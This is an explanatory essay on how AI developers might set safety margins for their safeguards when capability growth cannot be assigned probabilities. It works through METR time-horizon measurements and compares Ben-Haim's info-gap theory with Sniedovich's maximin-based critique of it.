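# Safety margins for AI capabilities when no probabilities can be given

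## What a safety margin is, and when probabilities are missing

An AI system's capability limit is the highest capability at which its safeguards are still adequate. Its safety margin is the gap between that limit and the capability its developer estimates it to have. Engineers leave a similar gap between the load they expect on a bridge and the load that would break it, but with AI the estimated capability keeps rising.

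Suppose a developer has just tested its best model and will run the full tests again in six months. By then, more training and better tools will have made the model more capable. Safeguards such as monitoring what the model does, limiting who may use it, and securing the files that hold it take time to build, so the developer has to decide today how much capability they must withstand in six months. If it plans for too little, the safeguards will become inadequate before the next tests, but if it plans for too much, it will spend money and block useful work to protect against a capability that may not arrive.

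### Counting a margin in doublings

To put numbers on this decision, the developer needs a unit. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models typically finish the tasks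 they can do several times faster than people.

Say the developer measures a horizon of 40 hours, one working week, and believes that its safeguards would stay adequate up to 320 hours. (Both figures are invented.) The margin is eightfold. It is also three doublings, from 40 to 80 to 160 to 320. For an estimate E and a capability limit L,

margin in doublings = log₂(L / E).

Doublings are a convenient unit because horizons have grown exponentially. METR compared several curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line. In hours, the same margin is 280, but that figure alone can't be used to judge how long the margin will last, because a model at 40 hours gains 280 hours in three doublings and a model at 400 hours gains them in less than one.

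### Three unknowns

The developer does not know exactly how capable the model is today, how fast it will improve before the next test, or how capable it must be to become dangerous.

Tests of today's AI capabilities come with error bars. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put them at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models, which were starting to exceed what the test could measure. The same month, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but by May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

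The choice of tasks matters more than the error bars. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, a difference of between five and seven doublings. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Yet *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relays METR's November results, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. The tasks and the scoring differ, so the two figures can only be compared roughly. Still, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is a few hours by one measure and about forty by the other. That gap is three doublings or more, at least as large as the invented developer's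 entire margin.

The horizon's growth rate is also unknown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months. Over a six-month wait, the horizon would therefore go through a little under one doubling at the long-run pace and about 1.7 at Faisal's.

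The pace may be changing too. METR worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and had no confidence in that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

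The capability limit is harder to determine than either, because it depends not only on the model but also on the safeguards, what people try to do with the model and how often they can try. A success rate of 50% is a sensible midpoint for a measurement, but someone who can make twenty attempts may need only a model that succeeds one time in ten. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In practice they are not independent. METR reports that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied only on the rest. Because repetition helps a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others, the developer cannot infer the capability limit from the time horizon.

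The limit can also move while the model stays the same. For the developer, one new trick for getting round a filter would suddenly lower the capability limit. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that people's future behaviour is partly unpredictable because they act on what they know, and no one knows today what will be discovered tomorrow. He treats this as a central cause of severe uncertainty.

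All three unknowns meet in one inequality. The safeguards last until the next test if

log₂(L / E) ≥ e + t / T,

where e is the number of doublings by which the test understated the model, t is the number of months to the next test and T is the number of months per doubling. With t at six months, the developer's position looks like this:

| Case | True limit over estimate, in doublings | Test error | Growth in six months | Left over |
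|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, test accurate | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, test accurate | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, true horizon twice the measured one | 3 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| The same, with a capability limit of 160 hours instead of 320 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

None of the values in these rows is extreme, but an ordinary test error, growth at the recent pace and a capability limit that is wrong by a factor of two are together enough to use up an eightfold margin.

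### Risk, uncertainty and severe uncertainty

If the developer knew how probable each row was, it could calculate the chance that the safeguards fail and decide whether to accept it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for situations like this. In his account, people facing risk know how the outcomes in a group of instances are distributed, either by calculation or from statistics of past experience. People facing uncertainty do not, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to a group of instances. A fire insurer has records of thousands of similar houses, while an AI developer has a few earlier models and a single history of growth, which may have changed pace partway through.

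Knight observed that people facing a single decision still use odds. They turn an opinion into the form "a successes in b trials" and then feel about it as they would about any other probability. But they lack the group of cases that would show whether the odds are any good.

Severe uncertainty is a more demanding notion. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, identifies it by three features in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012): a poor point estimate (the single best guess at the unknown quantity), a vast uncertainty space (the set of all values the quantity could take) and a likelihood-free description of what is unknown. Sniedovich writes as a critic of info-gap theory, Ben-Haim's method for making decisions under severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim describes such uncertainty more loosely, as "a lack of information, a deficiency of understanding, or the potential for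 surprise". Sniedovich's stricter version is more useful here because each feature can be checked against the AI case.

The estimate is certainly poor for the capability limit, and it is also poor for the growth rate. Whether it is poor for today's horizon depends on the question. An uncertainty of a factor of two on METR's own tasks is tolerable, but a difference of a factor of 40 or more between kinds of task is not. The uncertainty space is vast, because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude and the developer has no natural upper bound to use.

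The absence of likelihoods is more debatable, since some numbers do exist. Infobae reports that one of METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9 times, came with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes that an index of benchmark results is sound, but METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR's overall range was wider. So the developer has probabilities that depend on the index being sound, but no agreed probability that it is. It has even less to go on for the capability limit. AI capability nearly meets the strict definition of severe uncertainty, and much of the disagreement about margins is over how far to trust the partial probabilities.

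### What "likelihood-free" rules out

Treating a quantity as likelihood-free means making no claim that any value in the uncertainty space is more or less likely than another. This rules out both probabilities and rankings such as "a doubling is more likely than a tenfold jump".

It also excludes an even spread of probability. Sniedovich (2007) points out in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that assuming all values are equally likely turns the uncertainty into risk. The assumption is also less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on the scale. For example, if the horizon at the next test could be anything from 40 to 10,240 hours (eight doublings), the chance that it exceeds 320 hours is 97% with probability spread evenly over the hours, but 63% with probability spread evenly over the doublings. Someone who doesn't know the horizon has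 no reason to prefer either scale.

People most easily make the mistake of assuming, without evidence, that values near the estimate are more likely than values far away. Knight described this habit in business people, who see other results as "more and more improbable" the further they lie from what they expect. A developer makes the same assumption by reasoning that "capability would have to reach eight times our estimate before the safeguards failed, so we are probably safe." The factor of eight is a margin, but the conclusion follows only if large errors are rarer than small ones, and a likelihood-free description does not include that premise. Drawing wider and wider rings around the estimate does not supply it either. Sniedovich treats such rings as a way of organising the space, with the estimate as a reference point, and regards any suggestion that the truth lies near the centre as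 a violation of the idea of severe uncertainty.

The premise may well be true of AI capability. A developer whose past estimates were usually close could cite that record as evidence for it. The developer would then be claiming to know something about likelihoods, and others could examine that claim.

### Local and global robustness

Ben-Haim calls a decision robust if its outcome is satisfactory "despite large error in the information and understanding" behind it. The methods differ on how much error to allow for, and where.

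Sniedovich's polemical tutorial *A Guided Tour of Info-Gap's Robustness Analysis* (2009) illustrates the difference between local and global robustness with two circles. The large circle contains every value the unknown quantity could take, and the small circle inside it surrounds the point estimate. Local robustness means that the safeguards are adequate everywhere in the small circle. Global robustness means that they are adequate everywhere in the large one, or at least at a sample of points chosen to represent all of it. The tutorial calls the region between the circles "No Man's Land" because nothing there affects a local analysis. The local result would be the same even if the large circle were ten times wider.

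The developer's eightfold margin covers a small range around the estimate, extending three doublings from it. By itself, the margin gives no information about how many possible values lie outside that range or how likely the true value is to be among them. Does a margin that is robust only near a point estimate give real protection when the estimate is poor?

There are four main ways to set a safety margin when probabilities are missing. Info-gap theory starts from the best estimate and selects the decision that can tolerate the largest error in it while still meeting a stated requirement. A second approach requires safeguards to cover the whole range of possible capabilities, and often uses maximin, which selects the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. A third is for the developer to assign probabilities anyway, even rough ones, and act on them. The fourth is a fixed safety factor,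 a standard multiple that a profession settles on after studying its failures and then applies without working out the odds in each case.

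## The case for a margin measured outward from the best estimate

The developer has a best estimate of how fast its model is improving but can't say how likely that estimate is to be wrong by any given amount. Ben-Haim devised info-gap theory for people in this position. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the disparity between what someone knows and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision. Users of the theory rank plans by how wrong the estimate can be before each plan fails, without assigning probabilities to the errors.

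One reason not to make up reasonable probabilities is that even a uniform distribution depends on the scale, as it did with hours and doublings. *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2017) illustrates this with an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which the answer depends on whether one describes an unknown material by its density or by the volume of one gram.

Ben-Haim's other reason matters more for safety. People fit a probability distribution to ordinary events, because those supply most of the data, and then use the ends of the curve to predict rare events. A curve of the wrong shape can fit the ordinary events well and still be badly wrong about the rare ones. Catastrophes are rare, so safety decisions depend on the part of the curve with the least data.

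### The parts of an info-gap analysis

An info-gap analysis needs a model of the system, a requirement and a description of what is uncertain. Published examples cover subjects such as toxic waste in rivers, interest rates and endangered animals. Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, a list of the theory's foundational writings up to 2023, contains no title about AI forecasting or AI safety. Ben-Haim's *Innovation Dilemmas* (October 2024) applies the theory to water supply. The example below uses his definitions, but the application to AI is not his.

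Suppose a developer measures a time horizon of 10 hours, and its safeguards would stay adequate up to 80 hours, a figure made up for illustration. The margin is three doublings, and the next test is in six months. Assume that the measurement is exact and the capability limit stays fixed, so that only the growth rate is uncertain.

The system model predicts the horizon at the next test:

H = E × 2^(r × t),

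where E is the measured horizon, r is the growth rate in doublings per month and t is the number of months to the test. The requirement is that H must not exceed the capability limit L.

This is a satisficing requirement, under which any result that is "good enough" counts equally. Ben-Haim takes the idea from the economist Herbert Simon and argues that people satisfice more often than they admit. Stockbrokers may advertise that they maximise their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of having beaten other brokers, which is the threshold they needed to clear. Similarly, a developer choosing safeguards needs them to be adequate at the next test, and in this model a horizon far below the limit is no safer than one just below it.

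The remaining part is the uncertainty model, which is a family of sets:

U(α, r̃) = {r ≥ 0 : |r − r̃| ≤ α × r̃}, for every α ≥ 0.

Here r̃ is the estimated growth rate, and the set U(α, r̃) contains every rate that differs from r̃ by at most a fraction α of r̃. If the estimate is 0.25 doublings a month, the set for α = 0.2 contains the rates from 0.2 to 0.3, and the set for α = 1 contains those from 0 to 0.5. Ben-Haim calls α the horizon of uncertainty, which is unrelated to the time horizon of an AI model.

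The developer could choose sets of a different shape, but they would have to obey two axioms:

- **Nesting:** if α is smaller than α′, then U(α, r̃) lies inside U(α′, r̃). A larger α always adds possibilities and never removes any.
- **Contraction:** U(0, r̃) = {r̃}. If the error is zero, the estimate is the only possibility.

The developer therefore doesn't know which rate in a given set is the true one, or how large a set must be to include it. The model puts no upper limit on α. The sets also group the possible rates without weighting them by likelihood.

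The developer needs some knowledge to choose the shape of the sets. If it had good reason to think growth could speed up but not slow down, it could use sets that extend only upward. If it had several unknowns and trusted some estimates more than others, it could let the less trusted ones vary more at each α. Ben-Haim advises using the strictest family of sets that fits what one knows.

Info-gap users start from the outcome they can't accept and find out how much error it would take to get there. *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes this from an ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes the inputs a little and sees what happens to the result. A sensitivity analysis is valid only for the range of inputs the analyst chose to try. Other methods cover the full range of each input, but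 someone has to know that range.

### The robustness radius

The robustness radius of a plan is the largest α up to which the plan meets its requirement for every value in the set. For a plan q it is

α̂(q, L) = max {α : H(q, r) ≤ L for every r in U(α, r̃)}.

To calculate the radius, the developer picks a value of α, finds the worst outcome that any rate in the set could produce, and checks it against the requirement. The developer then raises α until the worst outcome only just passes. If the plan fails even at α = 0, the radius is zero by definition.

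In the AI example this takes two steps. The worst rate in each set is the fastest one, (1 + α) × r̃. And because the developer has three doublings to spare over six months, the plan can tolerate 0.5 doublings a month, or one doubling every two months. Setting these equal gives

α̂ = log₂(L / E) / (r̃ × t) − 1 = 0.5 / r̃ − 1.

The radius depends on the estimate. METR and others have published doubling times ranging from 89 days to about seven months. If the developer thinks the horizon doubles every seven months, its estimate is 0.14 doublings a month and the radius is 2.5, so growth could be 250% faster than estimated before the safeguards became inadequate. The radius falls to 1.0 for a doubling time of four months and to 0.46 for 89 days.

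The breaking point is 0.5 doublings a month in all three cases. The developer has changed only its estimate of growth, not its safeguards or test date. So a radius of 2.5 doesn't mean the safeguards are five times as good as with a radius of 0.46. The radius is best for comparing plans from one agreed estimate, and the developer can compare radii from different estimates only if it remembers that the unit has changed.

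### Predicted outcomes have no robustness

Suppose the developer builds its safeguards to withstand exactly the capability it predicts. With a four-month doubling time, it predicts a horizon of 28 hours at the next test, so it sets L at 28 hours. Then log₂(L / E) equals r̃ × t, and the formula gives a radius of 1 − 1 = 0, which means the safeguards fail if growth is even slightly faster than estimated. The radius is also zero under the other estimates if the developer sets L at the predicted horizon, which is 18 hours for a seven-month doubling time and 41 hours for an 89-day one.

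This result does not depend on the formula for growth. When the requirement equals the predicted outcome, the plan just passes at α = 0. By the nesting axiom, any larger set contains the estimate and other values, and normally at least one of those values makes the outcome a little worse, so the plan fails. The only exceptions are cases where errors can't make the outcome worse, for example because it doesn't depend on the uncertain quantity. Ben-Haim (2024) summarizes this as "No model performs 'as advertised'" in *Info-Gap Analysis of Estimation and Forecasting*.

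People often choose between plans by comparing their predicted outcomes. But a plan has no margin for error if it must do as well as predicted, so none of the plans can be relied on to deliver those outcomes. Ben-Haim wants people to decide first what outcome they need, and then compare how much error each plan can take while still delivering it.

The other main lesson is that the price of robustness is a less ambitious requirement. If the requirement becomes easier, every α that passed before still passes, and larger ones may pass too. The radius can therefore stay the same or grow, but it can't shrink. In the AI example, the developer can ask less of its safeguards by having them last for a shorter time before the next test:

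| Months to the next test | Radius if doubling takes 7 months | Radius if it takes 4 months | Radius if it takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the slowest estimate of growth, the developer predicts that its safeguards will last for 21 months. Relying on them for all 21 months would leave no robustness to faster growth. If the developer relies on them for only six, growth can be up to 3.5 times as fast as estimated before the safeguards fail too early.

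The developer could also raise the capability limit by making the safeguards adequate up to 160 hours. This would add a doubling and, on the four-month estimate, raise the six-month radius from 1.0 to 1.7. Testing after three months with the original limit would raise it to 3.0. To reach 3.0 while still testing after six months, the developer would have to make the safeguards adequate up to 640 hours. This comparison assumes that tests are accurate and that the developer can act on a bad result immediately. If new safeguards take four months to build, a test after three months gives much less protection than the radius in the table implies.

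### When the plan with the best prediction is not the most robust

With a single plan, info-gap theory adds little to the statement that the plan tolerates 0.5 doublings a month. It is more useful when there are several plans whose ranking depends on the requirement.

Regan and colleagues worked through a case like this for the Sumatran rhino, which in the mid-1980s survived only in a few small groups. They compared moving animals to safer places, creating a new reserve and breeding rhinos in captivity. For each option they estimated the population's chance of surviving for 30 years under four possible causes of decline, then averaged over the causes. The averages were 19.5% for captive breeding, 14% for a new reserve and 9.5% for moving animals. Many of the numbers were the researchers' own judgments, offered as an illustration.

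Captive breeding had the best predicted outcome, but it did well mainly in the less likely cases. The most likely cause of decline, at 50%, was "demographic accidents", against which captive breeding gave the rhinos a 1% chance of survival and the reserve gave them 9%. Regan and colleagues then allowed both the survival chances and the probabilities of the causes to be wrong by a fraction α. We can calculate from their table how much error each option tolerates. If managers require at least a 12% chance of survival, captive breeding tolerates errors of 22% and the reserve 11%. If managers will accept 5%, the reserve tolerates 55% and captive breeding 51%.

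The two robustness curves cross where the required chance of survival is about 7%. Captive breeding is the more robust choice above that requirement, and the reserve is below it. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal. Managers therefore can't say which option is better until they have said what chance of survival they require.

An earlier decision analysis had favoured captive breeding. When managers tried it, the population failed to grow, and capturing wild animals harmed some of the groups they came from. The failure isn't good evidence for info-gap theory, though. Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons for it, including bad luck, and by their calculations captive breeding was the more robust option for any requirement above 7%.

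Ben-Haim's most common use of crossing curves is what he calls the innovation dilemma, in which someone has to choose between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. There is no reason to gamble on the new option if the familiar one clearly meets the need, but staying with the familiar one guarantees failure if it clearly doesn't. For example, an AI developer might have one safeguard that it has tested thoroughly up to 80 hours and a new one that its engineers expect to work up to 160. If the developer needs protection up to 40 hours, the tested safeguard is the better choice, even though the new one has the higher predicted limit. But if it needs protection up to 120 hours, only the new one has any robustness. Most real needs lie between such extremes, so the developer has to work out where the curves cross.

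Errors can also be welcome. The opportuneness function answers the question of how wrong the estimate must be before an outcome much better than expected becomes possible:

β̂(q, W) = min {α : the plan achieves W for at least one r in U(α, r̃)},

where W is the wonderful outcome. With a four-month doubling time the developer expects its safeguards to last for 12 months. It would be delighted if they lasted for 18, which would happen if growth were a third slower than estimated, so β̂ is 0.33. A small β̂ is good, because only a small surprise is needed, while a large α̂ is good because it takes a large surprise to do harm. Ben-Haim accepts that people working on technological safety care mostly about robustness, but he suggests using opportuneness to choose between plans that are about equally robust.

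### Forecasting with a model that fits the past less well

So far the estimate has been the natural starting point, with a margin around it. Ben-Haim (2009), in *Info-Gap Forecasting and the Advantage of Sub-Optimal Models*, argues that forecasters should sometimes use a different number from the one that best fits the data, because they have reasons to expect a change that has not shown up in the data yet. A developer that thinks AI progress is about to speed up is in a similar position.

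His simplest example is a quantity that grows by a constant factor at each step. Past data put the factor at 1.05, but the forecaster suspects it may drift upward, so the uncertainty sets extend only upward, from 1.05 to (1 + α) × 1.05. The forecaster may use any factor, but the forecast must be within some allowed error of the truth.

By Theorem 1, for any positive allowed error, some forecasting model fits the past less well than the best-fitting one but is more robust. The theorem requires some technical conditions (for instance, the quantity can't be zero). The most important one in practice is that the uncertainty must be lopsided, so that errors in one direction can do more damage than errors in the other.

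The theorem holds in the growth example because the uncertainty model allows the growth factor to rise above 1.05 but not to fall below it. A forecast succeeds if the truth lands within the allowed error on either side, so with a forecast of 1.05, the lower half of that band covers only values the model excludes. Raising the forecast moves the band onto values that can occur. This can at most double the robustness, which happens when the band starts at 1.05. If the growth factor could rise or fall equally, moving the forecast would not increase robustness.

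The paper claims a larger gain. It reports that, with an allowed error of 5%, a forecaster using 1.05 tolerates a 5% error in the growth factor, while a forecaster using 1.2 tolerates 19%. This contradicts the paper's own formula. If the estimated growth factor of 1.05 is exactly right, a forecast based on 1.2 is already 14% too high, which exceeds the allowed 5%, so its robustness is zero. The 19% figure comes from a part of the formula that applies only when the allowed error is above 14%.

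The theorem still holds despite this mistake. With an allowed error of 5%, a forecaster using 1.10 tolerates 9.8%, about twice as much as one using 1.05. With an allowed error of 15%, a forecaster using 1.2 tolerates 29%, and one using 1.05 tolerates 15%. For forecasts two steps ahead with an allowed error of 50%, the paper gives 34% for a forecaster using 1.2 and 22% for one using 1.05, and these figures do follow from the formula.

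Ben-Haim's real-world example has the same problem. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks in the United States, a forecaster wants to predict the European Central Bank's next interest rate for overnight loans. The rate is 5.25% and has been unusually stable for 14 months, so the data suggest no change, but economic reasoning suggests a cut. Ben-Haim asks for a forecast that would miss by no more than 2% of the current rate even if the bank cut the rate by as much as 10%, and arrives at 4.83%. Six days later the bank announced 4.75%, so the forecast missed by only 1.5%.

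But 4.83 is not robust in his sense. It is within the allowed error only if the bank cuts its rate by between 6% and 10%. If the bank had left the rate at 5.25, or cut it by the usual quarter of a point, the forecast would have missed by more than 2%. To cover everything from no change to a 10% cut, the forecaster would have to allow an error of 5% and predict 4.99. The announced rate would also have been within that error, but narrowly.

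So 4.83 came close because a large cut was a good guess, and that guess did not come from the robustness calculation. Ben-Haim himself writes that an informed observer may well have predicted the rate without any quantitative analysis, and that he only wanted to illustrate the procedure.

What could an AI developer take from this? If it has good reason to expect faster growth, it can defend using a faster rate than past data suggest, and Theorem 1 gives it a precise argument for doing so. This would help with decisions where forecasting too high and too low are both costly, such as how many people to hire for monitoring. It would not make a given set of safeguards any safer. In the main example the safeguards fail when growth exceeds 0.5 doublings a month, and that remains true whichever rate the developer puts in its forecast. (A second theorem in the paper concerns when more robustness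 also means a better chance of success.)

### Planning without a worst case

Instead of starting from an estimate, a cautious developer could work out the worst thing that might happen before the next test and prepare for that. Ben-Haim has no objection to this when someone can name a meaningful worst case. If the plan's outcome would be tolerable even in that case, the plan is robust and nothing more is needed.

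Ben-Haim objects that under severe uncertainty people often can't name a useful worst case. They can always name a formal one, such as everything the laws of science permit, but preparing for that may be uselessly conservative. A useful worst case has to separate extreme events that could really happen from those that are impossible or negligible. When people barely understand a process, or the process is changing, they may not even know what a typical case looks like. He gives the examples of climate models, where serious scientific disputes can make it impossible to put a confident bound on the errors, and new species, which may alter an ecosystem in unknown ways.

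A developer has the same difficulty with growth over the next six months. It could choose a worst case of one doubling a month, but someone might discover a training method that produced two. If it raised the figure to two, nothing would rule out three. Ben-Haim makes the general point in a 2019 post for Integration and Implementation Insights, where he says that however bad things look now, they could be much worse. At one doubling a month, a 10-hour horizon would reach 640 hours by the next test, and at two it would reach about 41,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work. The developer would have to pick a figure, and that figure would determine the safeguards, but it would have no more evidence for the figure than it had for a probability.

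Info-gap theory lets the developer calculate the radius from an estimate, a capability limit and a date, without first setting an upper bound on growth. The developer can then make a claim that others can dispute, such as "Our safeguards hold unless growth is more than twice our estimate." METR or a regulator could compare that claim with evidence about training runs and past forecasts. "We have prepared for the worst" is harder to check, because it depends on what the developer was willing to imagine.

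Ben-Haim also worries about people who refuse to act because they can't be sure of anything. He quotes John Locke's remark about a man who would sit still and perish because he had no wings to fly. The developer's estimate of growth may be poor, but it contains some information, and info-gap theory lets the developer use the estimate without claiming it is accurate.

The theory has no rule for when a radius is large enough, and Ben-Haim leaves this to the analyst's judgment. He thinks people may have confidence in the decision over a wide range of errors if the radius is large, but only near the estimate if it is small. The developer in the example has a radius of 0.46 with a doubling time of 89 days. Going back to the seven-month estimate would raise the radius to 2.5 without any change to the safeguards. Someone still has to decide whether an error of 46% is large for a forecast of AI progress,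 and Sniedovich objects that no analysis of the area around the estimate can settle that.

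## The objection that a local margin ignores the uncertainty it is meant for

Sniedovich has argued since 2006 that info-gap theory is unfit for severe uncertainty, the problem Ben-Haim built it to solve. In his *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he calls the theory a "voodoo decision theory" and describes a campaign to contain its spread in Australia, where ecologists had taken it up.

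He also accuses Ben-Haim of presenting old mathematics as new. That matters less to someone setting a safety margin, since an old method can still be good, but the proof behind the accusation makes the main objection easier to follow.

### The proof that info-gap is a maximin model

Maximin comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald, who developed it around 1940. In his 2007 paper, Sniedovich sets it out as a game. The decision maker chooses a decision d, and an opponent called Nature then chooses whichever state of the world s does the most harm:

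max over d of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) ]

Here f is the decision maker's payoff, and S(d) is the set of states Nature may choose from after the decision maker chooses d.

To get the info-gap model, Sniedovich lets the decision maker choose both a plan q and a horizon of uncertainty α. Nature may then pick any value in U(α, ũ), the set of values within α of the estimate ũ. The payoff is α if the plan meets its requirement at that value, and zero if it doesn't.

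The developer's safeguards last six months if growth is at most 0.5 doublings a month, and it estimates growth at 0.25. If it chooses α = 0.8, Nature can pick any rate up to 0.45. The safeguards hold at all of these rates, so the payoff is 0.8. If it chooses α = 1.2, Nature can pick 0.55, the safeguards fail, and the payoff is zero. The best choice is α = 1, which is the robustness radius calculated earlier for a four-month doubling time.

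The same thing happens with any plan. Nature can cut the payoff to zero as soon as the set contains one value at which the plan fails, so the most the decision maker can secure is the largest α whose set contains no such value. That is the definition of the robustness radius. (The opportuneness function is a different kind of game, in which Nature helps the decision maker.)

In his books of 2001 and 2006, Ben-Haim called his theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". According to Sniedovich, neither book mentions Wald's rule.

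Ben-Haim replied in 2012 that info-gap and min-max (Wald's rule, stated in terms of losses) answer different questions, and that only min-max requires a bound on the uncertainty. He did not point to any mistake in the proof.

Ben-Haim and Sniedovich disagree partly over terminology. Ben-Haim uses "min-max" to mean fixing a set of possibilities and minimising the greatest damage within it. Sniedovich uses "maximin" for every model that has the form above, whatever its payoff and sets. Info-gap theory is a maximin model in Sniedovich's sense but differs from Ben-Haim's min-max method. Some info-gap users have described the relationship similarly. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes a paper in which Wintle and colleagues write that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding the worst outcome at successive horizons of uncertainty.

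Ben-Haim and Sniedovich also disagree about whether a worst case exists. In a 2019 book chapter, Ben-Haim argued that an info-gap model usually has none, because a larger α always allows something worse. Sniedovich (2022) replies in *Review 2-2022* that a quantity can have a worst value over an unlimited range, as the sine function does. Ben-Haim's description fits AI growth better, since a faster rate always means a longer time horizon. But this doesn't support his claim that info-gap is not a worst-case analysis, because the user needs a worst case only within each set and finds one at every step of the calculation.

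### The radius of stability

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, identified the robustness radius with the radius of stability, a measure that mathematicians and engineers had used since about 1960.

Suppose an electrical network is stable under its present load. To find its radius of stability, an engineer considers loads further and further from the present one, in every direction, until one makes the network unstable. The distance to that load is the radius. The info-gap calculation is the same, except that it starts from an estimate instead of the present load and checks whether the requirement is met instead of whether the network is stable.

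Sniedovich accepts the use of the radius of stability for small disturbances. An engineer who knows the present load has a reason to examine the loads near it. A developer that has guessed the growth rate of AI can do the same arithmetic, but the guess may be wrong, and the developer may have no good reason to start from it. In a 2012 article for ecologists, Sniedovich concluded that models based on the radius of stability are "utterly unsuitable" when the uncertainty space is vast and nobody can assign likelihoods.

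Info-gap users have seldom addressed the comparison with the radius of stability. Sniedovich reports in *review 3 2022* that a January 2022 search of the scholarly literature gave 1,270 results for "info-gap decision theory", but only 40 for "info-gap" together with "radius of stability", most of them leading to his own work. These counts are evidence of neglect and don't bear on who is right.

### The invariance theorem

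A second theorem in the 2007 paper is the formal basis for the main objection. If the best plan has a robustness radius of α̂, that radius stays the same however large the uncertainty space is, as long as the space contains the set U(α̂ + ε, ũ) for some small positive ε.

The nearest value at which the plan fails limits the radius. Values further out can't change the result, because any set large enough to include them also includes that nearest value.

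The developer with a radius of 1.0 might at first believe that growth cannot exceed 0.6 doublings a month, then learn of a new training method and conclude that 3 is possible. Its safeguards would still fail above 0.5, and their radius would still be 1.0. But the share of the range it considers possible that lies beyond the breaking point would have risen from one sixth to five sixths.

Sniedovich concludes that info-gap theory "does not deal with the severe uncertainty aspect" of a decision and ignores it. As a description of the safeguards, the radius should be invariant, just as the load that would break a bridge doesn't change when manufacturers start building heavier lorries. But the radius is misleading as a measure of how well protected the developer is, because it stays the same even when that protection gets worse.

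Sniedovich illustrates the point with a treasure hunt in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008). The hunters search carefully around Brisbane on a wild guess, although the treasure could just as well be in the Simpson Desert or central Melbourne.

But he goes too far when he adds that the true value is "very likely" to lie outside the region the analyst has checked. If nobody can assign likelihoods, nobody can say whether the truth is probably far from the estimate or near it. Even if the region is tiny compared with the whole space, the chance that it contains the true value need not be small. In his 2022 review he makes the more careful claim that nothing guarantees the true value is more likely to be near the estimate than anywhere else, and that is enough for his argument.

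He also complains that info-gap users break the rule of "garbage in, garbage out" by feeding a guess into a model and calling the resulting decision robust. The developer's breaking point of 0.5 doublings a month doesn't depend on the estimate, but a bad estimate does undermine the claim that the safeguards can tolerate a 100% error, and any choice of plan based on that percentage.

Sniedovich accepts that good data and long experience sometimes support an estimate, and that examining the values near it then makes sense, but he denies that such cases involve severe uncertainty. He therefore argues against Ben-Haim that if the estimate is good, nobody needs a special theory for severe uncertainty, and if it is bad, the analyst has no reason to concentrate on the values near it.

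### An investment that depends on the estimate

Sniedovich supports the objection with a simplified version of an investment problem from Ben-Haim's 2006 book. An investor divides one unit of money between two securities. Each will pay an unknown amount per unit invested, and the investor needs a total of at least 10.

Suppose the investor estimates that the first security will pay 16 and the second 14. The most robust decision is to put 3/5 of the money into the first. This decision has a radius of 7.21, meaning the total stays at 10 or above for every pair of payments within that distance of the estimate. If the investor had estimated 20 for both, the most robust decision would be to put half into each, with a radius of 14.14.

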